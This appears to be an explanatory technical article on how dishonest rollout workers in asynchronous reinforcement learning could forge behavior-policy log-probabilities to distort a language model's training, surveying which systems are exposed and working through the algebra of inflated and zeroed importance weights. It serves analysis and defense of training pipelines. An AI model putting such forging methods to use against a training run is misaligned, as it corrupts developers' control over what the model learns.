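# Forged behavior-policy log-probabilities in asynchronous reinforcement learning

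## What is a behavior-policy log-probability, and why would a trainer need it?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a prompt. A program or another model scores them, and the trainer updates the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong.

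In asynchronous reinforcement learning, separate machines called rollout workers keep generating answers while the model's weights change. By the time the trainer (the trusted machines that compute the updates) processes an answer, the model version that generated it is out of date. A standard correction compares the answer's probability under the current version with its probability under the old one. The logarithm of the probability under the old version is the behavior-policy log-probability. If strangers own the workers, the trainer may receive this value as a number in an uploaded file. A dishonest owner can write any number there, and a deliberately false value is called a forged log-probability.

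### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the sampling software draws one. Reinforcement learning has a general name for a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions: a policy, written $\pi$. A complete response sampled for a prompt is a rollout. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities,

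$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before position $t$.

Multiplying thousands of probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store, so software works with their natural logarithms. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.693, one with probability 0.9 has −0.105, and one with probability 1 has 0, the maximum. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, the log-probabilities of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 sum to −2.408, which is the logarithm of 0.09, the product of the probabilities. A response of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 log-probabilities, all computed with a particular set of weights. The same text has different log-probabilities after the weights are updated.

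### The gradient and the advantage

The trainer wants weights $\theta$ that raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

For each token, the gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage $A$ scales the move, and is positive for a response that scored above some baseline and negative for one that scored below it. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and only reduces the noise, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored.

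*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If all four answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the group would add nothing to the policy gradient.

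Some variants leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping it, which turns the advantages in the example into 0.75 and −0.25. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the motive: groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong have small standard deviations, so dividing by them inflates the very easy and very hard prompts. An evenly split group has its advantages doubled, while a group of eight with a single success has them tripled. (The group mean does include the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but Han and Hu show that for a group of $G$ responses this only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$.)

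### How a rollout comes to be several updates old

The gradient formula requires $y$ to come from the current model, $\pi_\theta$. A synchronous system comes close to this by alternating between sampling a batch and updating the model. This leaves hardware idle, because the update cannot start until the longest response in the batch is complete, and a reasoning model's responses vary enormously in length (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *AREAL*). Their system runs sampling and training continuously on separate machines, and it trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs.

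The two jobs also run best on different software. Sampling produces one token at a time, and engines such as vLLM and SGLang are built to do this quickly. Computing gradients requires a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating it, because one forward pass computes the log-probabilities of all its tokens at once.

When sampling and training run side by side, the model may be updated between sampling a rollout and training on it. Staleness is the number of updates between the version that sampled the rollout and the version trained on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the updates that happen while the worker is still writing and those that happen while the finished rollout waits in a queue. Some workers, including those in AREAL, load new weights in the middle of a response and continue,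 so one response can contain tokens from several versions. If the first half of a response comes from version 10, the second half comes from version 12, and the trainer picks it up at version 15, then its average staleness per token is one update from writing plus three from waiting, or four in total. In the paper's setup, the worker therefore records each token's log-probability and the version that produced it.

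Placing workers far from the trainer adds delay. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from contributors' machines around the world. Sending out 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, so the workers sampled with weights at least two steps old.

The evidence on how much stale rollouts harm training varies with the setting. In a trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that the reward curve with delays of up to four steps matched the synchronous one. Fu and colleagues allowed a staleness of 4 for programming and 8 for mathematics, with a modified objective to compensate. But Li, Ling and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly early in training as they admitted older rollouts, most clearly at a limit of eight updates.

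### Correcting for age with a ratio

Statisticians have a general method for learning about one distribution from samples of another, called importance sampling. Call the policy that wrote the text the behavior policy, $\mu$: a particular model version together with its sampling settings. Let $f(y)$ be any quantity whose average under the current policy $\pi$ the trainer wants. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y) f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\Big].$$

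The middle step multiplies and divides by $\mu(y)$. It works as long as $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to everything that $\pi$ might produce. The fraction $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the importance ratio.

In a simple example, a policy has only two possible answers. Each had probability 0.5 when the worker sampled, and training has since changed the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

| Answer | Reward | Old probability (log) | Current probability (log) | Ratio |
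|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 (−0.693) | 0.6 (−0.511) | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 (−0.693) | 0.4 (−0.916) | 0.8 |

The current policy earns 0.6 on average. A plain average over the old samples gives 0.5, because A makes up only half of them. Weighting each sample by its ratio gives the correct average, 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. In practice, the trainer gets the ratio by subtracting log-probabilities and exponentiating. For A, −0.511 minus −0.693 is 0.182, and $e^{0.182}$ is 1.2.

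The same correction fixes the gradient. Suppose the toy policy has a single weight, the log-odds of answer A. The true gradient of expected reward with respect to that weight is 0.24. The unweighted old samples give 0.20 if the trainer uses raw rewards and 0.25 if it first subtracts a baseline of 0.5. Weighting the samples by the ratios gives 0.24 in both cases.

This holds for averages over many samples, but an estimate from a small batch can be far off. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on simulation methods, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. The usual cause is a small denominator. If the old policy gave an answer once in a thousand samples and the current one gives it once in ten, the ratio is 100, and a single such sample can outweigh the rest of its batch.

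### One ratio per token, or one per response

A language model generates a response one token at a time, so the trainer can take the ratio for each token or for the whole response. The identity above requires the whole-response ratio, which is the product of all the token ratios. For long responses, this product can become very large. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library, gives an example in which every token ratio is 1.1. The product is about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100 tokens.

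Many systems therefore use token-level ratios, multiplying each token's gradient by its own ratio. These ratios are far less noisy, but Han and Hu explain that each one corrects only the choice made at its position and does not account for the preceding text also having come from the old policy. Strictly speaking, the trainer is then optimizing a stand-in for the expected reward.

As a compromise, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, normalize the response ratio for length by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which means averaging the log-ratios over the response and exponentiating. In the example with 1.1 at every token, the result is 1.1 at any length. Such ratios stay very close to one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues began clipping them at 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 below and 0.27 above for token-level ratios. But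 *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the normalized ratio is no longer the exact correction for the response, so it remains biased.

In July 2025, Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team argued that a token-level ratio adds noise without correcting anything, because it rests on one sample from each next-token distribution. In December, several of the same researchers partially defended token-level ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and observed that the product of many such terms is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ when the deviations are tiny. Under that condition, the token-level gradient approximates the whole-response gradient. Over 100 tokens with ratios of 1.001, the sum gives 1.100 and the product 1.105. With ratios of 1.1, the sum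 gives 11 and the product 13,780. Token-level ratios are therefore sound while the two policies are close, but the approximation fails as the policies drift apart.

The choice of ratio also determines whether one wrong denominator changes the weight of a single token, as with token-level ratios, or of every token in the response, as with either kind of response ratio.

### Three probabilities and two factors

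Age is only one reason why $\pi$ and $\mu$ differ. Even with identical weights and the same text, the sampling software and the training software return slightly different token probabilities. This difference is called the training-inference mismatch, and *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* found that it is sometimes significant. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trace it to the different low-level routines that each side uses for speed, and add that even the same software can give different outputs for the same input. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small selection of their parameters, amplify the problem because a tiny numerical difference can change the selection.

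Three probabilities for the same token are therefore in play. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, label them as follows (the example values are illustrative):

| Symbol | Software | Weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{\text{old}}$ | sampling | old | 0.500 |
| $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | training | old | 0.495 |
| $\pi_\theta$ | training | current | 0.600 |

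The total ratio splits exactly into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{discrepancy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

In the example, the discrepancy factor is 0.99, the staleness factor is about 1.212, and their product is 1.2. Guan and colleagues argue for controlling the two factors separately. A discrepancy factor far from one marks a token whose numbers are unreliable, whereas a similar staleness factor may simply mean that the model has learned something.

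The two also behave differently over time. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured both during 40-step runs on arithmetic puzzles, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. When the sampler ran in FP8, an 8-bit number format, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token in log-probability, or about 2% in the ratio. With the more precise 16-bit format BF16, it was below 0.001. When the sampler kept its initial weights, the part due to staleness grew about a hundredfold over the run. Even small per-token errors add up, and on long responses the FP8 discrepancy summed to 8.9, a factor of several thousand in the whole-response ratio. The models were small and the runs short, so these sizes may not carry over to larger ones.

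Sampling settings can also make a token's chance of being drawn differ from the probability the model gave it. With top-p sampling, the software discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If it discards a tenth of the total probability, a token to which the model gave 0.45 actually had a 0.50 chance of being drawn. Li, Zhou and Lan note that the sampler has to report the rescaled probability, since the text was drawn from the rescaled distribution. A worker whose software reports the original probability sends a wrong denominator without intending to deceive.

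The middle probability, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is often the hardest to obtain. Guan and colleagues describe systems in which the trainer has updated its weights and discarded the old ones before the rollout arrives, and a response that spans several versions would need several sets of old weights. Without $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the trainer can still compute the total ratio if it has $\mu_{\text{old}}$, but it cannot separate the effect of numerical noise from the effect of stale weights.

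### Where the denominator comes from

The trainer computes the numerator itself, because it has the current weights in memory and must run the submitted text through them anyway to get a gradient. The denominator is the probability of that text when it was sampled on another machine, with older weights and different software. Han and Hu state that both token-level and whole-response corrections need the sampling engine to return the probabilities it used. The verl documentation describes a "bypass mode" that uses those returned values unchanged, which saves the trainer a forward pass.

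Recording behavior-policy log-probabilities is routine inside one company's data center, where a wrong value comes from a bug or a rounding difference and benefits nobody. When a stranger's machine reports the value, its operator may have a reason to lie. INTELLECT-2 accepted rollouts from such machines but computed the denominators of its probability ratios on the training cluster, with newer weights, so a forged value could not affect the ratios. A design that uses the log-probabilities workers report is open to the attack.

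A trainer can't detect a forged log-probability from the rollout's text alone. Sampling sometimes picks unlikely tokens, and a token drawn with probability 0.5 looks the same as one drawn with probability 0.1. To check whether a reported −2.303 (probability 0.1) should have been −0.693 (probability 0.5), someone has to run the text through the model again, using the weights and sampling settings that generated it, and allow for the differences that software produces even without forgery.

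## Which training systems use the log-probabilities that workers report?

A forged log-probability can affect training only if the trainer uses it. Some trainers use the worker's reported value to compute the denominator of the importance ratio, some compute the denominator themselves, and some don't use one. INTELLECT-2 accepted rollouts from strangers' machines but computed its own denominators. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, used the sampling engine's log-probabilities, but ran on a cluster that its developers controlled. A system is exposed only if it accepts rollouts from strangers' machines and uses the log-probabilities they report. Public documentation does not clearly show that any network active in 2026 did both, though one called grail may have.

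### Five choices of denominator

A sampling engine computes each token's probability to draw the token, so it can record the value with almost no extra computation. The trainer can then divide by this reported value. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues) describes a run that did this with log-probabilities taken directly from vLLM.

Alternatively, the trainer can compute the log-probabilities itself by running the submitted text through its own copy of the model. The easiest way is to use the weights it holds when it starts the batch, as INTELLECT-2 did. Those weights are newer than the ones that generated the text, so the ratio leaves out every update made in between.

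Recomputing with the weights that wrote the text gives the right value, apart from the small numerical differences between sampling and training software. In synchronous training this is easy, because the trainer has not updated the model yet. In asynchronous training the old weights may be gone. Guan and colleagues compare three ways to get the value anyway:

- The trainer stores snapshots of recent versions and reloads the one it needs. This takes memory and loading time.
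- A separate copy of the model scores old text while the main copy keeps training. This takes hardware away from other work.
- The trainer stops the workers just before each update, collects their unfinished responses, and scores them while the version that wrote them is still loaded. No old weights need storing, but sampling keeps stopping.

If all of these cost too much, the trainer can approximate the old policy. One method interpolates between the reported log-probability and the current one, with a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

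$$\log \pi_{\text{prox}} = \alpha \log \mu + (1-\alpha) \log \pi_\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}} = \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

The reported value $\mu$ is still in the formula. For a token with a current probability of 0.6, an old probability of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the ratio is about 1.10 if the worker correctly reports 0.5 and 2.45 if it reports 0.1. Guan and colleagues show that this kind of interpolation only shifts the limits at which clipping and masking act on the original ratio, and does not recover the old policy. They adopt a different approximation, PPO-EWMA, in which the trainer scores the text with a running average of its own past weights. The average itself contains nothing from the worker.

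A system can also avoid the problem by training only on text sampled with the current weights. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, describes a version of GRPO that sends new weights to the sampler after every update and so needs no importance sampling. Another version sends them less often, for example every ten steps, and needs importance sampling. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* states that with its trainer's default of one update per batch of samples, the clipped GRPO objective reduces to the unclipped one.

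| Denominator | Example | Were the workers trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Value reported by the worker | INTELLECT-3 | Yes, on a dedicated cluster |
| Recomputed with newer weights | INTELLECT-2 | No, anyone could join |
| Recomputed with the old weights | verl in synchronous training | Yes, same process as the trainer |
| Approximation of the old policy | PPO-EWMA | Yes, in a research setup |
| None | On-policy GRPO on Fireworks | Yes, hosted by the provider |

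### INTELLECT-2 ignored its workers' log-probabilities

Prime Intellect, which develops software for training models on scattered computers, published its account of the INTELLECT-2 training run in May 2025. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and used 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. Outside contributors supplied the machines that generated rollouts, while Prime Intellect controlled the trainer and the validators.

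A worker downloaded the latest weights from relay servers and compared their checksum with the one the trainer had published. It then asked a server which training step still needed rollouts. A formula based on the worker's address, the step number and its number of earlier submissions determined its prompts, so it could not pick easy ones. The worker generated responses with vLLM and uploaded them in a file with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations. Validators checked the file, and the trainer read only files that passed. If a file failed, the network penalized and removed the worker. Generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so it made sense to give that work to outsiders.

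Each rollout step used 4,096 responses, 16 to each of 256 prompts. The trainer divided them into eight batches of 512 and updated the weights after each batch. Because the delay was at least two rollout steps, the rollouts came from weights at least 16 updates old.

Jaghouar and colleagues followed verl's example and computed the denominators with "the policy at the start of the optimization step". Li explains that verl's standard mode scores the responses at the start of a training epoch, before any updates, so the phrase most likely refers to the weights before the first of the eight updates. On that reading, the ratios in the first batch were one, and the ratios in the eighth batch compared weights seven updates apart. But the text in the eighth batch came from weights at least 23 updates old, so the ratios did not correct for at least 16 of those updates.

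The run went well enough without the correction, although leaving it out looks like a serious omission. Task rewards rose significantly in both main experiments, in line with the team's earlier trial on a small model.

Jaghouar and colleagues say they did not use the workers' log-probabilities because vLLM's values "turned out to not be numerically stable". They designed checks for dishonest contributors who might substitute smaller models, cut responses short or hand-pick prompts. Their choice of denominator also protected against forged log-probabilities, since no log-probability a worker reported could change a ratio, but they did not present it as a defense.

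### How prime-rl came to use the sampler's probabilities

Prime Intellect wrote a training framework for INTELLECT-2, called prime-rl, and has continued to develop it. Later versions divide by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout. An earlier documentation page, Prime Intellect's *Async*, multiplies the advantage by

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu},\, \delta\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is that policy and $\delta$ is an upper limit. The same page sets the default delay at two steps, to leave time for sending weights over the internet in decentralized training. Anyone who used this version with strangers' machines, and took $\mu$ from what they reported, would have had the exposed combination. The page does not mention a run that did.

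Outsiders had no chance to change the log-probabilities on their way to the trainer in INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters published in November 2025. It was trained on a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. The reinforcement learning stage used 60 machines with eight GPUs each, 44 for generating rollouts and 16 for training. The machines were on a single high-speed network under one scheduler, and a coordinating process passed the rollouts from vLLM to the trainer.

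The workers in this run loaded new weights in the middle of a response, so the trainer would have needed several old versions of the model to recompute the probabilities exactly. Using the sampler's values avoided this, because vLLM had already computed each token's probability with the version that generated it.

Importance sampling requires the probabilities with which the tokens were drawn. INTELLECT-2's developers avoided vLLM's log-probabilities because of their numerical quirks, but those quirks were present when vLLM drew the tokens, so its probabilities are the correct ones. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, a usage guide to verl, writes that many implementations mistakenly treat the trainer's recomputed policy as the one that generated the text, and blames this mistake for collapses in training. Senghaas and colleagues likewise found that differences between the inference and training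 engines could crash a run several days in. They kept vLLM's values in the denominator and dropped tokens whose importance ratio fell outside an allowed range.

By this standard INTELLECT-2 used the wrong denominator, but no worker could forge it. Switching to the sampler's probabilities made the correction more accurate but also made the trainer depend on a number that comes from the machine doing the sampling. This dependence is harmless on a company's own cluster.

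The current documentation, Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, keeps the sampler's probability. Its default loss, called IPO, can be written in terms of the ratio $r_t = \pi(y_t)/\mu(y_t)$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big[\,b\,(\log r_t)^2 - a\,m_t\,r_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $\hat{A}_t$ is the token's advantage, and $a$ and $b$ are settings. The switch $m_t$ is one if $\pi(y_t)$ and $\mu(y_t)$ differ by no more than a set limit, and zero otherwise. The behavior probability $\mu(y_t)$ determines whether the token counts toward the reward term, how much it counts, and how large the penalty is for moving away from the old policy, so a false value would distort all three.

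In the documentation's code, the loss function takes the current policy's log-probabilities as `trainer_logprobs` and those of $\mu$, the policy at the time of the rollout, as `inference_logprobs`. An example computes the ratio by exponentiating `trainer_logprobs` minus `inference_logprobs`. Prime Intellect also blocks any configuration that would feed text from a separate, fixed model into this loss, because the loss needs the live model's own sampling log-probabilities.

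### The option to reuse or recompute in verl

Many teams use open-source libraries that let them choose whether to use the log-probabilities that workers report. In verl, the standard "decoupled" mode recomputes them by running the rollouts through the training software before updating the model. Bypass mode skips this pass and uses the sampler's values. For diffusion models, which generate images, verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* (2026) puts the extra pass at about 20% of the time per step.

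In verl, a separate setting determines whether the reported values still affect training after recomputation. Li explains that decoupled mode can also correct for the difference between the two engines by multiplying each token's gradient by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the reported probability. The recomputed probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$ then cancels out, which leaves the total ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$.

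The following table shows the effect of a dishonest worker reporting a probability of 0.100 for a token whose true sampling probability is 0.500. The recomputed old probability is 0.495 and the current probability is 0.600. The factors are shown before any clipping or masking.

| verl setting | Honest report | Forged report |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled, no correction for engine differences | 1.21 | 1.21 |
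| Decoupled, with correction | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Bypass | 1.20 | 6.00 |

Recomputing log-probabilities therefore protects a trainer from forged values only if its loss doesn't use the reported ones. The same is true of the approximations above. PPO-EWMA doesn't use the reported value in its reference policy, but Guan and colleagues also list a version that corrects for engine differences, which divides by $\mu$ again.

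An advantage of the two-factor version is that the trainer can inspect $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ separately. If both values come from the same weights, this factor should be close to one for an honest worker, whereas the forged report gives 4.95. The check is less reliable in asynchronous training because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the weights the trainer uses for its "old" probabilities are often newer than the ones that generated the text. The factor then also reflects the weight updates made in between, so an honest report can look wrong.

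verl also has a fully asynchronous mode, which by default takes the old log-probabilities from the sampler because they must match the weights that produced the tokens. The example trainer for Atropos, a reinforcement learning framework from Nous Research, records log-probabilities during the rollout and uses them in the ratio. The library ms-swift has an optional filter that drops some low-scoring responses when the policy has drifted too far. According to swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, this filter uses the sampler's log-probabilities when they are available. A false report could therefore change which responses the trainer keeps, even if the trainer never used it to weight them.

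### grail and the search for an exposed network

The closest match among networks that operated in 2026 is grail. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for useful computing work. grail's rollout workers, called miners, are anonymous and earn more when they submit more valid rollouts. A central trainer uses the rollouts to update the model.

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes the first version, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Miners generated rollouts in one window of about six minutes, and the trainer learned from them in the next window while validators were still checking them. The trainer used a length-normalized importance ratio for the whole response. Miners reported a log-probability for every token, and validators compared a sample of these with the correct model's values.

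grail thus had untrusted workers, reported log-probabilities and importance ratios. What remains unclear is whether the trainer put the reported values into the ratios. Templar Research does not specify the denominator. The README in the code repository, one-covenant's *grail*, lists importance sampling among the trainer's features, but says that miners record log-probabilities "for proof construction", meaning as evidence for the validators. The trainer could have computed its own denominators, either with its latest weights or with the earlier checkpoints that it had published for the miners.

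one-covenant's instructions for miners assign sampling to one GPU and calculating log-probabilities to another, which runs the model in Hugging Face's software. An honest miner would then report a recomputed value instead of the probability with which the sampling engine drew the token. If training used the reported values, the denominator of the importance ratio would be slightly off even without forgery.

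Later versions also kept rollouts for longer. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), grail trained 7-billion-parameter models from a buffer that held rollouts from several windows. The trainer favored newer rollouts and made up to eight updates per window. The importance ratio matters more for such old data. The paper also reports that the trainer took only verified rollouts into the buffer, which would have stopped training from running ahead of the checks, as it could in the first version.

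grail then lost its developers. On April 10, 2026, the team behind it, Covenant AI, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that the team's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting control over its work. Steeves denied the claims of centralization, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026), which also reported on April 12 that community miners were reviving Covenant's three subnets, the separate projects within Bittensor. grail was one of them, as subnet 81.

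Ten days later, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* said the restart had happened, using the open-source code and without a central operator. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services, and its article is mostly about a different subnet. It does not say whether anyone took over grail's trainer. The restart alone doesn't show that training resumed, because miners can produce rollouts and validators can check them while no model learns from the results. If someone did restart the trainer from the same code, it would have started with whatever denominator Covenant had chosen.

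## What does a false log-probability do to the update?

A false log-probability changes how much the trainer learns from a piece of text, but it doesn't turn a rewarded answer into a penalized one. If a worker reports a probability lower than the true one, the trainer gives the text too much weight, and nothing in the formula limits the excess. If the worker reports a higher one, the trainer gives the text too little weight, though the weight can't fall below a floor.

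These results follow from algebra under three assumptions: the behavior policy generated the text, the checker scored it correctly, and the trainer uses the importance ratio without clipping or masking it. The numbers are worked examples, not measurements from training runs. Real systems usually limit the ratio, which removes part of the distortion.

### The ratio for one token

Let $\ell$ be a token's true log-probability under the behavior policy, and let the worker report $\ell + e$. The error enters only through the denominator:

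$$\hat r = \exp\big(\log \pi - (\ell + e)\big) = r\,e^{-e},$$

where $r$ is the honest ratio and $\hat r$ is the one the trainer gets. Call $c = e^{-e}$ the forging factor. It equals the true probability divided by the reported one.

If a token's true behavior-policy log-probability is −1.0 and its current log-probability is −0.9, the model has become slightly more likely to produce it, and the correct ratio is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

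| Reported log-probability | Implied probability | Error $e$ | Forging factor $c$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (true) | 0.368 | 0 | 1 | 1.105 |
| −3.0 | 0.050 | −2.0 | 7.39 | 8.17 |
| −10.0 | 0.00005 | −9.0 | 8,103 | 8,955 |
| −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.449 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.407 |

The last row shows the lowest ratio a false report can produce. The denominator is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the ratio cannot fall below the current policy's probability of the token, here 0.407. For the same reason, the forging factor cannot fall below the token's true old probability. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.99, the most extreme overstatement lowers its ratio by only 1%. Neither has an upper limit, because the worker can report a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

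*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same asymmetry in unintentional numerical differences between the sampling and training software. The ratio stays between the training software's probability and one when the sampling software gives the higher probability, but has no upper bound when the sampling software gives the lower one. On a mixture-of-experts model, a few very large ratios raised the paper's upper bound on the gradient's squared error to more than twenty times the bound for no correction.

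The ratio has a floor only if the trainer rejects log-probabilities above zero. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan et al., 2015) analyzes a more general formula in which the denominator need not be a probability and can be infinite, which gives the sample a weight of zero. If the trainer doesn't check for positive values, a worker can remove any token from the update in the same way, by reporting a very large log-probability. At the other extreme, reporting −90 for the token in the table gives a ratio too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

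### A forged weight acts like a different advantage

For a whole response $y$, let $\hat\mu(y)$ be the probability that the worker reports and $\mu(y)$ the true one. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\frac{\mu(y)}{\hat\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

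The false log-probability multiplies the true ratio by $c$. The true ratio still corrects for the sample's age, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient with an advantage of $c \cdot A$ instead of $A$. With token-level ratios, each token has its own factor, so a worker can also scale the advantage for one phrase in a response without changing it for the rest.

Dudík and colleagues derived an equivalent result for logged decisions, such as which advertisement a website showed and whether the visitor clicked. If the logged chances of showing each advertisement are wrong, the estimate of a new policy's value converges to the value that policy would have if every reward were multiplied by the true chance divided by the logged chance. They assume the error does not depend on what happened in that round. A dishonest worker can violate this assumption, because it reports the probability after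 seeing the response, and often after it can tell whether the answer is right. The derivation above still holds, since $c$ can be any positive function of the response.

Because $c$ is always positive, the update still makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Corrupting the checker is a stronger attack. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO and similar methods drive a model toward wrong answers once the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

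Accuracy can still fall for a while, even though every response pushes in the right direction. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 80% of the time, a rare correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The baseline is the mean reward, 0.9. A worker reports the rare answer's probability as 0.001 instead of 0.1, so its forging factor is 100. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the step size is 0.1, the expected update raises the wrong answer's probability from 10.0% to 10.3%. With the true probability, the update would have lowered it to 9.9%. The forged update favors the rare answer so strongly that the common answer loses probability, some of which goes to the wrong answer. The wrong answer still has the lowest rescaled advantage of the three, so the forged objective doesn't favor it in the long run.

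Inflation also matters far more than deflation when many workers contribute. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that when a batch mixes text from several behavior policies, the token-level correction is applied to each trajectory using its own policy, before averaging. One worker's false reports therefore rescale only that worker's rollouts. If the worker supplies 1% of all rollouts and inflates the weight of a certain kind of answer a hundredfold, the average weight for those answers is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, about double. Deflating the weight to zero lowers the average only to 0.99.

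### A hundredfold weight and a hundred copies

A forged importance weight can also be read as a false count of how often a response was sampled. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the importance weights is equivalent, up to an overall scale, to drawing the samples from a different distribution. With a forging factor of 100, the trainer averages as if the response had appeared 100 times as often as the current policy would produce it.

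A weight of 100 applied in a single step moves the model further than training on 100 copies of the example one after another. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) starts from the principle that an example with weight $h$ should count as $h$ identical examples. Software usually multiplies the gradient by $h$ instead. When a model learns from the copies in sequence, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches the target, but the single step multiplies the initial gradient by $h$ and overshoots.

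Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens at 50% each, with a learning rate of 0.1 on the log-odds. A hundred separate updates toward the first token, each with advantage 1, raise its probability to about 90%. A single update with a weight of 100 raises it to 99.3%. Optimizers that rescale each step by recent gradient size reduce this jump, but the forged sample still largely determines the step's direction.

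### Two correct answers, one favored

A forger who cannot get wrong answers reinforced can still influence which correct answers the model favors. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient depends on whether a response is correct, not on how the model divides its probability among the correct ones. The reward therefore does not counteract a shift from one style of correct answer to another.

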